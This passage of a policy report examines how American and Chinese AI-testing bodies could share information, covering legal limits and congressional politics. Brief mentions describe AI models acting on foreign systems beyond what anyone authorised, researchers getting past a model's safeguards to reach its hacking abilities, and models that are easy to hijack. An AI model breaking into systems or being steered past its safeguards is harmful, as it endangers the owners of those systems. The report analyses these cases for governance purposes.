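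Al-Sayed's main objection is that the nuclear centres work because governments report their own actions, whereas a private developer is the first to have the facts about an AI accident. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed therefore considers a channel pointless unless states regulate AI companies and can hold them accountable. "Pointless" goes too far, because a channel could still carry reports of the accidents that companies do disclose, as well as questions from victims. But the Medicare dates support most of the argument, since nine-tenths of the delay came before any Australian agency had heard from OpenAI. Lim and Kok also noted that the American proposal gives companies no role.

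The last danger is that one side reads silence as hostility, and a reliable channel would make this worse. Say that Beijing finds an American model on a ministry server and at first considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. It also expects Washington to send a false story about an accident after 10% of deliberate attacks. If Washington reports only 20% of real accidents, then the probability of an attack, given silence, is

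(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Suppose Beijing detects an incident that it thinks is equally likely to be an American attack or an accident, and that Washington would falsely report an accident in 10% of attacks. If Washington reports only 20% of real accidents, its silence raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to just 53%. If Washington reports 90% of them, silence raises the estimate to 90%. A warning also becomes more reassuring, because the probability of an attack after receiving one falls from 33% to 10%.

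These figures are invented, but they show why the two sides need a rule for what to do when one hears nothing from the other. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its model had done in Australia, so in the first weeks Washington may be silent only because nobody there knows about the incident. The receiver should have to ask before it draws a conclusion, and the other side should have to answer within hours, even if only to say that it is checking.

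A warning would work only if someone on the other side answered. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easily achievable and that the question was whether the two countries would use it well. The "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology recommend could begin with a test message every week and a notice of a minor accident every few months. The officers on duty would then know each other's names and message formats, and both governments would find out quickly if one side had stopped answering.

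## What do the laws of both countries allow?

American and Chinese testers may discuss almost anything that either side has already published. American law also allows joint research and standards work, as long as the results are meant for publication. Whether American law allows unpublished material to be shared depends mainly on what the information is and who receives it. Chinese law uses broad definitions, so what it allows depends heavily on how officials interpret them.

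### When a conversation counts as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, administers them. The 2018 law behind the regulations defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", which has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI. Information that doesn't meet the definition is not subject to the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

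A test score probably doesn't meet it. If CAISI tells a Chinese colleague that a model answered 40 of 100 dangerous questions, that doesn't help anyone build or run the model. An explanation of how to get better answers from the model is more likely to qualify, because it concerns how to use software.

Sharing technology can count as an export even if nothing is shipped. BIS counts a spoken or written exchange with a foreigner as a "release" of technology, as well as letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it. If this happens inside the United States, BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, which lawyers call a deemed export. A CAISI engineer who explained controlled source code to a Tsinghua professor in Maryland would therefore be exporting it to China. The rule also covers exchanges abroad, so meeting in Singapore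 wouldn't avoid it.

Many exports need no licence, however. Software that isn't on BIS's list of sensitive items can usually be sent to China without one, unless the recipient or the purpose is restricted. Ordinary testing software probably isn't on the list, so for CAISI the recipient may matter more than the content.

More rules apply to weapons. The Energy Department regulates nuclear technology, and the State Department regulates military equipment. BIS also restricts what Americans may do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CAISI would need much more legal advice before comparing tests on bomb design or nerve agents than before comparing tests on programming.

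### Published work, joint research and standards

BIS doesn't control unclassified technology or software that the public can get and freely share. A report qualifies if it is posted online or presented at an open conference. Most open-weight models should qualify too, since anyone can download them.

This exclusion also covers some material before it is published. Under the BIS rules, a researcher may send a foreign co-author a manuscript, dataset or algorithm if the researcher intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. If CAISI staff and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a paper comparing their results on an open-weight model, they could therefore exchange drafts and task-by-task scores while they worked on it.

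"Fundamental research" is also exempt. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption covers scientists at federal agencies even when the agency reviews their work before releasing it, so CAISI wouldn't lose it merely because NIST reviewed a paper.

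The research exemption covers what a project produces, but not controlled material that goes into it. If CAISI gave the private tasks in PortBench, one of its programming tests, to a Chinese laboratory for a joint study, it couldn't rely on the exemption. It would also lose the exemption for any resulting technology or software that it decided to withhold, such as a program that automatically finds ways around a model's safeguards.

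Standards work has its own exemption, which covers writing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, and the procedures for checking whether a product meets it. The material must be lightly controlled, and the standard must be public or meant for publication. In 2022 BIS extended the exemption to every organisation on the Entity List, partly because Americans in standards bodies often didn't know whether another member was listed or whether they needed a licence to talk to it.

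CAISI could therefore share some unpublished software with the drafters at TC260, the Chinese standards committee, if both were working on a public standard for measuring biological uplift. But all of these exemptions depend on an intention to publish, so they suit a comparison of methods far better than a confidential warning about a particular model.

### What the Entity List does to a meeting

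The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items, on top of the rules for their country. It doesn't forbid Americans to talk to them. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) says that a company may deal with a listed organisation but should treat any transaction as a "red flag" and be careful.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of CnAISDA's eight members, was added to the Entity List under Trump. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 25 March 2025, two months after he returned to office, and appeared in the Federal Register three days later. Accounts differ on which administration listed BAAI, possibly because a similar listing was made under Biden. On 16 January, BIS (2025) published a rule that added several companies belonging to Zhipu (now Z.ai).

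BIS accused BAAI of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the academy rejected the accusations, saying that its research was publicly accessible and that it took part in international dialogues on AI safety. Both accounts could be true, since an institute can publish most of its work and still help the armed forces. The Federal Register rule gives BIS's conclusion but not its evidence.

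BAAI needs a licence for everything the regulations cover, including some foreign-made products, and BIS's default is to refuse. The same rule lists no other member of CnAISDA, but BIS changes the list often, so an American host would have to recheck every institution before each meeting.

Suppose that CnAISDA holds a workshop in Shanghai and a BAAI researcher attends. CAISI's staff can present a published report and answer questions about it. If they show the source code of unpublished testing software, that counts as releasing it to BAAI, because BIS applies an employer's restrictions to its employees. CnAISDA could ask the researcher to leave, but that would be awkward because BAAI is one of its founding members. Giving the code to Tsinghua instead wouldn't avoid the restriction if CAISI knew that Tsinghua would pass it on to BAAI.

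According to the FAQs, joint research with a listed university is lawful if it stays within the definition of fundamental research. The same presumably holds for a listed research academy. The listing of Zhipu (Z.ai) would create a different difficulty if CAISI wanted to warn the company privately about a fault in one of its models. A plain description of the fault would probably not require a licence, but a program that reproduces it might.

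Removing BAAI from the list would be harder than adding it. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. The Defense Department alone could therefore keep BAAI on the list, even if everyone else wanted it in a technical channel.

Trade politics affects whom these lists cover. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change as part of the trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. China has a similar list, and in November 2026 it suspended its restrictions on 16 American organisations for another two months, also as a result of trade talks, according to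 Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both suspensions expire at about the same time, so a partner that is free to receive something in December might not be in late January.

American institutions are often more cautious than the law requires. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, reviews even guest lectures by people from listed organisations. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* says the laboratory's "general practice" is to decline such activities, and senior managers must approve any exceptions. Reviewers may ask for a visitor's passport, CV, sources of funding and past military connections. They also consider political and reputational risk, so the laboratory may decline a visit that is legal. CAISI may make its own decisions, but it would meet the same caution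 if it wanted to bring specialists from the national laboratories.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models showed how quickly the Commerce Department can change what is allowed. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends such letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

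The letter required a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could receive Claude Fable or Mythos. According to Mayer Brown, the letter followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way past the safeguards and could use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone.

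Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but found no precedent for using that power to restrict every foreigner in the world.

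The letter also treated using a model over the internet as receiving an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and a bill to give BIS power over remote access was still pending in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as expanding laws on transferring technology to cover mere use.

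The difference would matter in a joint test where a Chinese specialist used a CAISI computer to type questions into an American company's model. Under the older opinions, CAISI would export nothing, because the specialist would see only the answers, but under the reasoning in the letter, it would export the model to China. CAISI should get a written opinion from BIS before it tries this.

The courts may never decide whether the department exceeded its powers. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on that ground, among others, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.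 One possible explanation is that informal limits continued after the legal ones ended.

For a Chinese institution, this means that an exchange with an American one can be lawful one day and need a licence the next, without a new law or any public notice. The exemption of 26 June is more encouraging, because it shows that the same official can also approve named recipients within two weeks. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so it could ask for a letter that authorises a technical channel in advance and lists the people and material covered.

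### The science agreement leaves out AI

The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. It sets general terms for joint work by government agencies, which then sign more detailed agreements with each other. There are about 40 of these detailed agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), and their subjects include standards and metrology, the science of measurement. NIST specialises in metrology, so a channel might fit under the 1979 agreement.

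But the version the two governments signed on 13 December 2024 excludes AI. The State Department said it covers only basic research and doesn't support the development of critical and emerging technologies, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, also lists AI as excluded, and includes climate, oceanography, geology and data on influenza and air quality among the permitted subjects.

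A lawyer could argue that the American wording excludes only development, and that testing a model isn't development. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) also describes the exclusion as covering work related to developing these technologies. The argument is reasonable, but few officials would want to base a sensitive project on it, especially as the Chinese description excludes AI work in general. The exclusion means that CAISI and a Chinese partner would need a separate arrangement, but it doesn't make AI cooperation illegal.

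The agreement is still useful as a model. It isn't a treaty, so the Senate didn't have to approve it. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* points to a promise that neither side will arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving, and to an annex on exchanging government data. American testers travelling to Shanghai would want that promise, and both teams would need something like the annex.

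China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) warns of a mismatch between the agreement's English and Chinese texts. The English text subjects joint work to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text uses a word for a lower kind of rule. The writer, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, feared that a Chinese ministry could use this difference to change who owns the results. CnAISDA's launch text had a similar mismatch over warning thresholds, so lawyers who read both languages should check any agreement between testers.

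#### Does the Wolf Amendment bind CAISI?

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in its annual spending laws since 2011, applies to NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not to NIST or CAISI. NASA and the White House office can't spend money on bilateral work with China unless a law specifically authorises the work, or they certify to Congress beforehand that it won't give China technology or data with implications for national or economic security.

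NIST is funded through the same annual spending bill as NASA, so Congress could extend the restriction to CAISI by adding a few words. For now, the amendment matters more to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office and was a possible participant in the AI talks. His office also manages the science agreement for the United States, even though the amendment limits its spending on such cooperation.

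The office took part in talks with China in 2011, and Congress's auditors concluded that doing so broke the law. The Justice Department disagreed because, in its opinion, Congress couldn't stop the president from choosing that office to conduct diplomacy. A president who wanted Kratsios to attend talks could make the same argument, but wouldn't need it to send CAISI's staff.

### Chinese rules on secrets, data and espionage

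China's state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Government bodies and public institutions classify information at one of three levels and need approval before giving classified information to foreigners. A 2024 revision also requires them to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. CAICT, which belongs to a ministry, might treat its unpublished, unclassified ratings of Chinese models as work secrets.

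China's Data Security Law of 2021 adds controls on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked or misused. Sending such data abroad requires a government security assessment. CSIS notes that working with data in China has become harder since the law passed.

China relaxed its rules on exporting data somewhat in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can now leave the country without an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data, and an organisation needn't treat data as important unless the authorities have told it to or publicly designated the data as important. Scores on a public benchmark should be easy to send abroad, but a record of how a model broke into a simulated power grid might not be.

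The same law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency without official approval. CAISI isn't a law enforcement agency, but it works with BIS, which investigates export control violations. A careful Chinese lawyer would want a written promise that test data wouldn't reach BIS.

China's counter-espionage law would probably worry individual testers the most. Since July 2023 it has covered documents, data and other materials "related to national security and interests", as well as state secrets and intelligence. The law doesn't define this phrase. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory who told CAISI how a Chinese model had failed a test couldn't be sure officials wouldn't call it espionage. The risk would be much smaller if a ministry had approved the exchange beforehand, which is another reason for the two governments to name the participants and subjects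 in writing.

China also controls technology exports. Since 2020 its list of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as certain kinds of speech recognition and algorithms that recommend content. Safety testers would not normally discuss these, but the government can add to the list.

### Reporting software flaws

AI models now find so many software flaws that testers will regularly come across unrepaired ones. China has had specific rules for handling such flaws since September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The platform passes the report to the police ministry's cybersecurity centre and to CNCERT.

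The rules also bar people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found a flaw in Microsoft's software during testing, it could tell Microsoft but not CAISI. If the flaw was in a Chinese company's product, the laboratory could not tell any foreign organisation or individual before publication.

Information would therefore flow unevenly. If CAISI warned a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw, the Chinese government would have the details two days later. Chinese testers would first need an exception from their government to share similar information with the American side. American officials would also have to assume that Chinese intelligence agencies could learn of the flaw while American computers were still vulnerable.

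American law is more permissive. BIS controls some technology for breaking into computers, but exempts reports to people responsible for repairing a flaw or coordinating the repair. Telling CNCERT about a flaw so that it can coordinate the repair should qualify, but sending a finished attack tool with the report might not. If an American agency found the flaw, the government would first decide through an internal review whether to disclose it or keep it secret for intelligence purposes.

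It is doubtful whether the Chinese rules apply to jailbreaks, because they cover security flaws in "network products" and their drafters had ordinary hardware and software in mind. The two governments could agree that the rules do not cover weaknesses in a model's refusals. Testers could then exchange jailbreaks without being subject to those rules, although secrecy and data laws would still apply.

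The table applies the rules to three exchanges between CAISI and a Chinese testing institution.

| Exchange | American law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| A published test method | Allowed, even with BAAI in the room | Allowed if the institution had permission to publish it |
| Unpublished test results | Plain scores are probably outside export controls. Source code and detailed techniques may need a licence, and almost certainly do for BAAI. Drafts of a joint paper are exempt. | Depends on whether officials regard the results as state secrets, work secrets or important data. Prior approval is the only safe course. |
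| An unpatched software flaw | CAISI may report it to those who will repair it, if the government agrees to disclose it. Attack tools may need a licence. | The institution may tell the product's maker, but not CAISI. A Chinese maker must report it to the government within two days. |

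## How do Congress and American politics limit engagement with Chinese AI institutions?

No American law bars CAISI from meeting Chinese testers. Congress could stop such meetings by cutting off funding, and it can already discourage them by asking officials to defend them in public. Most of the pressure comes from Republicans who fear that American research is helping the Chinese military. Opinion on AI safety talks between the two governments is more mixed. Two Republican senators have spoken in favour of them, while a Democratic senator thinks they would probably lead to theft of American technology.

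### How Congress can step in

The strongest tool is a spending rider, a condition Congress puts on an agency's money, such as the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA's work with China. Lawmakers then enforce the rider by questioning the agency. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar, Chairman Grassley Alert NASA, FBI to CCP-Linked Research Collaboration* describes letters in which two Republican chairmen asked NASA for its legal guidance on the amendment and asked how it identifies Chinese partners who join a project after NASA has funded it. If Congress extended the rider to NIST, CAISI could expect similar questions about every workshop.

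Congress can require reports by law, but members often ask for a briefing instead. According to his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked five senior officials in May 2026 for a briefing within 60 days on AI and national security, including policy towards China. Such a request has no legal force, but an administration that wants Banks's vote has a reason to comply.

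Congress can use hearings to question people on the record. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* that committees would question executives of Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, about exports and possible security breaches. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. A CAISI official who had shared something with a Chinese laboratory could face similar questioning.

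The Senate also has to confirm NIST's director. At Arvind Raman's hearing on 5 March 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about reports that NIST had tried to expel more than 500 noncitizen researchers. Raman said he knew of no such policy, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), and promised to seek the best talent with safeguards for research security. When Hickenlooper asked whether foreign researchers contribute to American leadership in science, Raman didn't answer directly. He now runs both NIST and CAISI, so his caution matters for any technical channel with Chinese institutions.

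Most inquiries begin with a letter. If it goes unanswered, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Members of the minority party usually can't do this on their own, so their letters are easy to ignore. In February 2026, two House Democrats gave NIST until the 25th to explain its treatment of foreign researchers, and they received no reply.

### The China committee and research ties

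The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party can investigate and make recommendations, but it can't send bills to the House floor. Its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, has made research links with China one of its main subjects. The committee's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) identified more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, worth over $2.5 billion. About 800 of the publications involved direct collaboration with Chinese defence organisations.

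*Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, written for a July 2026 hearing, reports that the number of publications had risen to about 2,400. But a count of co-authored papers is weak evidence of how closely the authors worked together, since one may have supplied a crucial design and another a single measurement. An author may also have changed employer between doing the work and publishing it. Still, even a much smaller number of projects with Chinese defence laboratories would justify questions about how the Pentagon chose its partners.

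The committee is mainly concerned with military research, but the rules it wants would cover other subjects too. On 14 May 2026 Moolenaar and Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. The bill would write into law steps that the administration had already taken, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). It would bar researchers with federal grants from collaborating on their research with anyone who has ties to an organisation on a government restricted list, as AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 19, 2026* (2026) explains.

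The bill's word "ties" could be read broadly. The Beijing academy BAAI, a member of CnAISDA, is on the Entity List. If a Tsinghua professor also held a post there, an American professor with a federal grant might have to drop a paper the two were writing together on AI testing, even if export law allowed it. The bill wouldn't bind CAISI's staff in the same way, because CAISI is an agency and not a grantee, but it could keep American academics out of a joint project.

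In October 2026 Moolenaar proposed that agencies favour universities with strong research security when awarding money, and that they be able to suspend rule-breaking universities without waiting for a criminal conviction. Separately, he asked the Pentagon to name more than 100 additional Chinese institutions as security risks. Longer lists would make the SIRA Act much broader without changing its text.

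The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, moved in the same direction without a new law. In a letter of 8 July, it said that from fiscal 2027 it would stop the researchers it funds from collaborating with listed organisations, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*. It had previously decided case by case. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported that the ban would also cover the organisations' employees.

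By December NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that research groups still objected to the weaker version, which they expect to complicate universities' compliance work and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. The groups represent institutions that would have to follow the rules, so their forecast isn't neutral. But NSF's decision to drop some proposals shows that organised objections can change such rules.

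| Measure | What it would do | Who proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRA Act (H.R. 8901) | Bar federal grantees from research with people tied to restricted organisations | Moolenaar and Banks, both Republicans | Introduced in May 2026. Moolenaar was still promoting it in October |
| GATE Act | Limit access to the national laboratories for people from adversary countries | Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, both Republicans | Introduced by June 2026 |
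| NSF collaboration rule | Stop NSF-funded work with restricted organisations | NSF | Announced in July 2026 and later softened |
| Annual defence bill (H.R. 8800) | Fund the military, possibly with stricter chip controls | The armed services committees | The House had passed its version by October |

Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

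Another proposal could affect meetings more directly. In August, Republican and Democratic lawmakers asked the administration to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). One vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group comes from a research institute of China's police ministry. Under a broad ban, CAISI's staff would need legal advice before helping that group improve a test.

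### Foreign scientists at NIST and the national laboratories

Early in 2026, NIST managers began announcing new limits on foreign researchers, but only by word of mouth, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*. NIST has about 3,400 employees and 4,100 visiting associates at its two main campuses, and researchers there estimated that several hundred were not American citizens. Under the new limits, international researchers could stay for no more than three years, although some doctoral projects at NIST take five to seven. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve each person's access. Agreements with people from countries that NIST considered high-risk, including China, would be reviewed first, by 31 March.

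Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, the two House Democrats who wrote to NIST, accepted the need to protect sensitive research but accused NIST of "secretive, slapdash policy changes", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Press NIST Over Reported Limits on Foreign Researchers*. On 6 March, the day after Raman's hearing, Burkhardt told staff by email that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates" and no fixed time limit. The hearing may have hastened the email, though NIST didn't explain the timing. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. Managers did not restore the contracts they had already shortened.

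NIST said it wanted to reduce risks to the country and make sure its foreign associates served its mission. Under its internal risk guidance, revised in 2025, links with universities in "foreign countries of concern" receive special attention, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. China is one of those countries. The guidance covers people who want to work at NIST, but a CAISI official proposing regular contact with Tsinghua would have to persuade managers who use it.

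Republicans want tighter limits on Chinese access to the Energy Department's national laboratories, where specialists have tested AI models for nuclear risks. In June 2026 Cotton and Lee told Energy Secretary Chris Wright that Chinese nationals had made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in fiscal 2025. The numbers were "not small, nor are they incidental", they wrote, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). They cited China's National Intelligence Law as a security risk. The count doesn't show how many visits involved sensitive work or led to leaks. If the GATE Act passed, CAISI would probably find it easier to meet Chinese specialists in Singapore than at an American laboratory.

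### Scrutiny of non-profits

Most contact between American and Chinese AI experts goes through think tanks and other non-profits, which depend on tax exemptions and donors. Congress has investigated many such organisations since 2023, according to a tracker in ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* (2026). In May 2026 the China committee and others wrote to several universities about their foreign gifts.

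The accusations about AI have concerned opposition to data centres. In June Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged China-linked campaign against American AI infrastructure (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September Moolenaar and Jason Smith, another House Republican, urged the tax authorities to look into non-profits that they accused of serving the same purpose (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

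Neither request was about AI safety dialogues. But a group that criticises American AI companies and also meets Chinese experts might fear that somebody will connect the two activities. It could reduce that risk by publishing its funding and the subjects of its meetings, and this would also help it answer a committee's letter.

### AI in the annual defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members try to add measures that might fail on their own. The 2018 law behind today's export controls passed this way. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported in August that Taiwan, AI and supply chains were prominent in the House and Senate proposals. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved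 another. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can go to the president.

In early December, Congress was still considering stricter controls on AI chips for the final bill. According to a Washington Sun headline, lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before acting. Chip controls wouldn't stop CAISI from comparing tests with Chinese institutions, but they could make Beijing less willing to talk. The same bill could also include a provision restricting or authorising CAISI's contacts.

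### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation, more than anything else, has led lawmakers to associate AI safety with theft. In distillation, a developer may query a rival's model tens of thousands of times to copy it. In April 2026 the White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. About a week later, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an inquiry into DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax.

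The joint investigation began with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Both American companies had built products on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quotes the claim that these decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". CAISI's tests showed that some Chinese models were easy to hijack, but not that using one in a product like Airbnb's endangers critical infrastructure.

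The inquiry ended in a joint report on 20 November. It covered the models' origins, training data and possible use of distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees also examined whether American companies have a good alternative to cheap Chinese models. That question is sensible because congressional disapproval alone won't stop a company from using a Chinese model if it can't afford an American one.

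Distillation creates a practical problem for a technical channel because testing a model can look much like copying it. If Chinese testers gave an American company's hosted model 200 tasks and ran each one 50 times, they would send 10,000 requests and save all the answers. The company couldn't tell from the volume alone whether they were measuring the model or copying it. This is a good reason to begin with open-weight models, which testers can run on their own computers.

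Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. An episode in July fits his view. Chinese AI companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to Congress while Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The timing doesn't prove that the accusation caused the refusal, and observers saw a wider change in China's approach to technology diplomacy.

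### What members of Congress say about the talks

In November 2023, Joe Biden announced that American and Chinese AI experts would meet. Before a date was set for the talks, which were held in Geneva, critics warned that the Chinese government couldn't be trusted, according to The Washington Times (2023). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, raised the same objection in 2026, when a Republican president proposed talks.

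| Who | View in 2026 | Main condition or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Jim Banks, Republican | For a narrow dialogue, against arms control | Each policy must serve America even if China cheats |
| Senator James Lankford, Republican | In favour | The two countries should agree on some limits |
| Senator Andy Kim, Democrat | Open to it | Needs to see the details |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Very wary | Theft of intellectual property |
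| Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Welcome it | Export controls must stay strict |
| 29 House Democrats | Want a sustained dialogue | It should include AI researchers |
| Senator Maria Cantwell, Democrat, and 16 colleagues | Want a formal agreement | Technology must be able to verify it |

Semafor collected the views of Lankford, Kim and Blumenthal after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee criticised almost everything about that visit except the planned talks. Their *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit* asked for a briefing on the talks and warned against a "Trojan Horse for technological surrender". They objected to the sale of advanced chips to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. An exchange of test methods that did not involve chips would avoid that objection.

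The House Democrats were more specific. On 18 September they asked the administration to seek shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, and measures to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). They also wanted the two governments to help American and Chinese AI researchers talk about safety. A week later the governments agreed on an incident channel but published nothing about researchers.

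Cantwell's group went further, wanting standards for developing and testing models and technical ways to confirm that each country was keeping its promises, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Specialists would have to design both, so this is the strongest congressional support for the kind of work CAISI does.

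#### A Republican test for cooperation

Banks rejected arms control because China has broken earlier promises and because AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. But he also wrote that some questions about keeping powerful AI under control were unresolved, and that Washington should raise with Beijing any policy America would want to adopt for its own security anyway, "even if we knew the PRC may cheat".

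Banks's rule limits the talks roughly to what game theorists call dominant strategies, meaning policies that leave a country better off whatever the other country does. America then doesn't need to trust China or inspect its laboratories, because the policy is worthwhile even if China breaks its word. If China adopts the same policy, both countries gain more.

| Exchange | Would America want to do its part if China gave nothing back? |
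|---|---|
| Publishing methods for testing models | Yes, and CAISI already does |
| Warning Beijing that an American model has broken into a Chinese system | Usually, since Beijing might otherwise suspect an attack |
| Showing Chinese testers private biology questions | No |
| Delaying stronger models | No, according to Banks, who wants America to reach key thresholds before China |

The rule's drawback is that it excludes agreements that would benefit both countries only if both kept them, which are the agreements Cantwell's group wants verification for. But it works well for a small exchange between testers, and an official could use it to defend the exchange to sceptical Republicans.

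Banks sent this letter on 13 May, the day before he and Moolenaar introduced the SIRA Act. He evidently saw no conflict between letting officials discuss AI risks with China and stopping grant-funded researchers from working with people tied to restricted organisations. Politicians who share this view would accept a channel run by CAISI under the official dialogue more readily than one run by universities, even if the same people took part.

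### Maximum lead, narrow talks, or none

Nearly everyone in the main camps wants America to stay ahead in AI. At a congressional hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the lead, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. The camps disagree about whether talks with China would endanger that lead.

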